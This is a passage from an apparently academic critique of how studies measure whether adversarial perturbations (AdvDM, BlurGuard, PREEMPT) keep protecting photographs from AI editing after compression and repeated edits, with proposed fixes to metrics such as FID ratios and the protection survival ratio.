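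Kim and colleagues call their adversary an "oracle". It selects the version whose edit is closest to the clean edit, which requires the clean photograph, and a real adversary doesn't have that. A real adversary would choose whichever result looked best, and that result might score differently. The worst case is also not a guarantee, because it covers only the listed methods.

Processing also changes the edits of clean photographs. To test whether the perturbation still has an effect, the experimenter should therefore put the clean and perturbed photographs through the same processing, edit both with the same seed, and compare the results. Comparing with the edit of the unprocessed clean photograph instead measures how far the adversary's edit is from the one they could have made from the original file. That difference includes any damage from the processing.

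A ratio of scores before and after processing can exaggerate the difference between methods. By FID, BlurGuard kept 93 percent of its effect after processing and AdvDM kept 38 percent, but their final scores were 107.9 and 98.3. AdvDM's ratio is low largely because its score before processing was more than twice BlurGuard's. The ratio also treats an FID of zero as no protection, but in sets this small even harmless noise can give a high FID. Reporting both scores alongside the control avoids these problems.

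Tang and Bharati tested compression and other ordinary processing in *PREEMPT* by comparing the processed picture with the original, without then running an editor on it. AdvDM's similarity to the original was 0.872 before compression and 0.874 after it, so the picture's features still differed from the original's by about the same amount. A test of protection also has to include the edit, because this similarity doesn't show that a later edit would fail.

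### Repeated editing

Adversaries can also edit a picture several times. Tang and Bharati tested chains of four steps, some with only AI edits and others mixing them with ordinary processing. They measured similarity to the original with networks suited to each kind of picture, such as face recognition for portraits.

Even without protection, a picture drifts away from the original as the edits accumulate. After four steps, clean pictures had an average similarity of about 0.49 in the chains of AI edits and 0.64 in the mixed ones. Tang and Bharati therefore repeat their comparison with unprotected pictures after every step of the chain:

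Δ(d) = S_clean(d) − S_prot(d)

where d is the number of steps, and S_clean and S_prot are the similarities of the clean and protected versions to the original. Δ was positive for all the perturbation methods they tested, so protection continued to have some effect throughout the chains.

Their main summary score is harder to interpret. The "protection survival ratio" divides the similarity after d editing steps by the similarity before any editing, and they treat a higher ratio as stronger protection. This makes sense for watermarks, where similarity measures how accurately software can still read a hidden message. For perturbations, however, low similarity after editing is supposed to show that the protection worked. After one edit, the ratio was about 0.31 for AdvDM and 0.73 for unprotected pictures, so the unprotected pictures would appear better protected than those treated with AdvDM.

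This problem also affects their finding that results after one edit poorly predict results over a longer chain of edits. One-edit scores explained only about 16 percent of the variation in a summary of the survival ratio over the whole chain. Repeating the analysis with Δ would show whether protections that do well after one edit also do well after four.

The largest value Δ can reach shrinks as the clean picture drifts. If similarity can't fall below zero, Δ can be at most 0.73 after one edit and 0.49 after four. A smaller Δ late in the chain doesn't necessarily mean that the protection has weakened, so researchers should publish both similarity curves as well as the difference.
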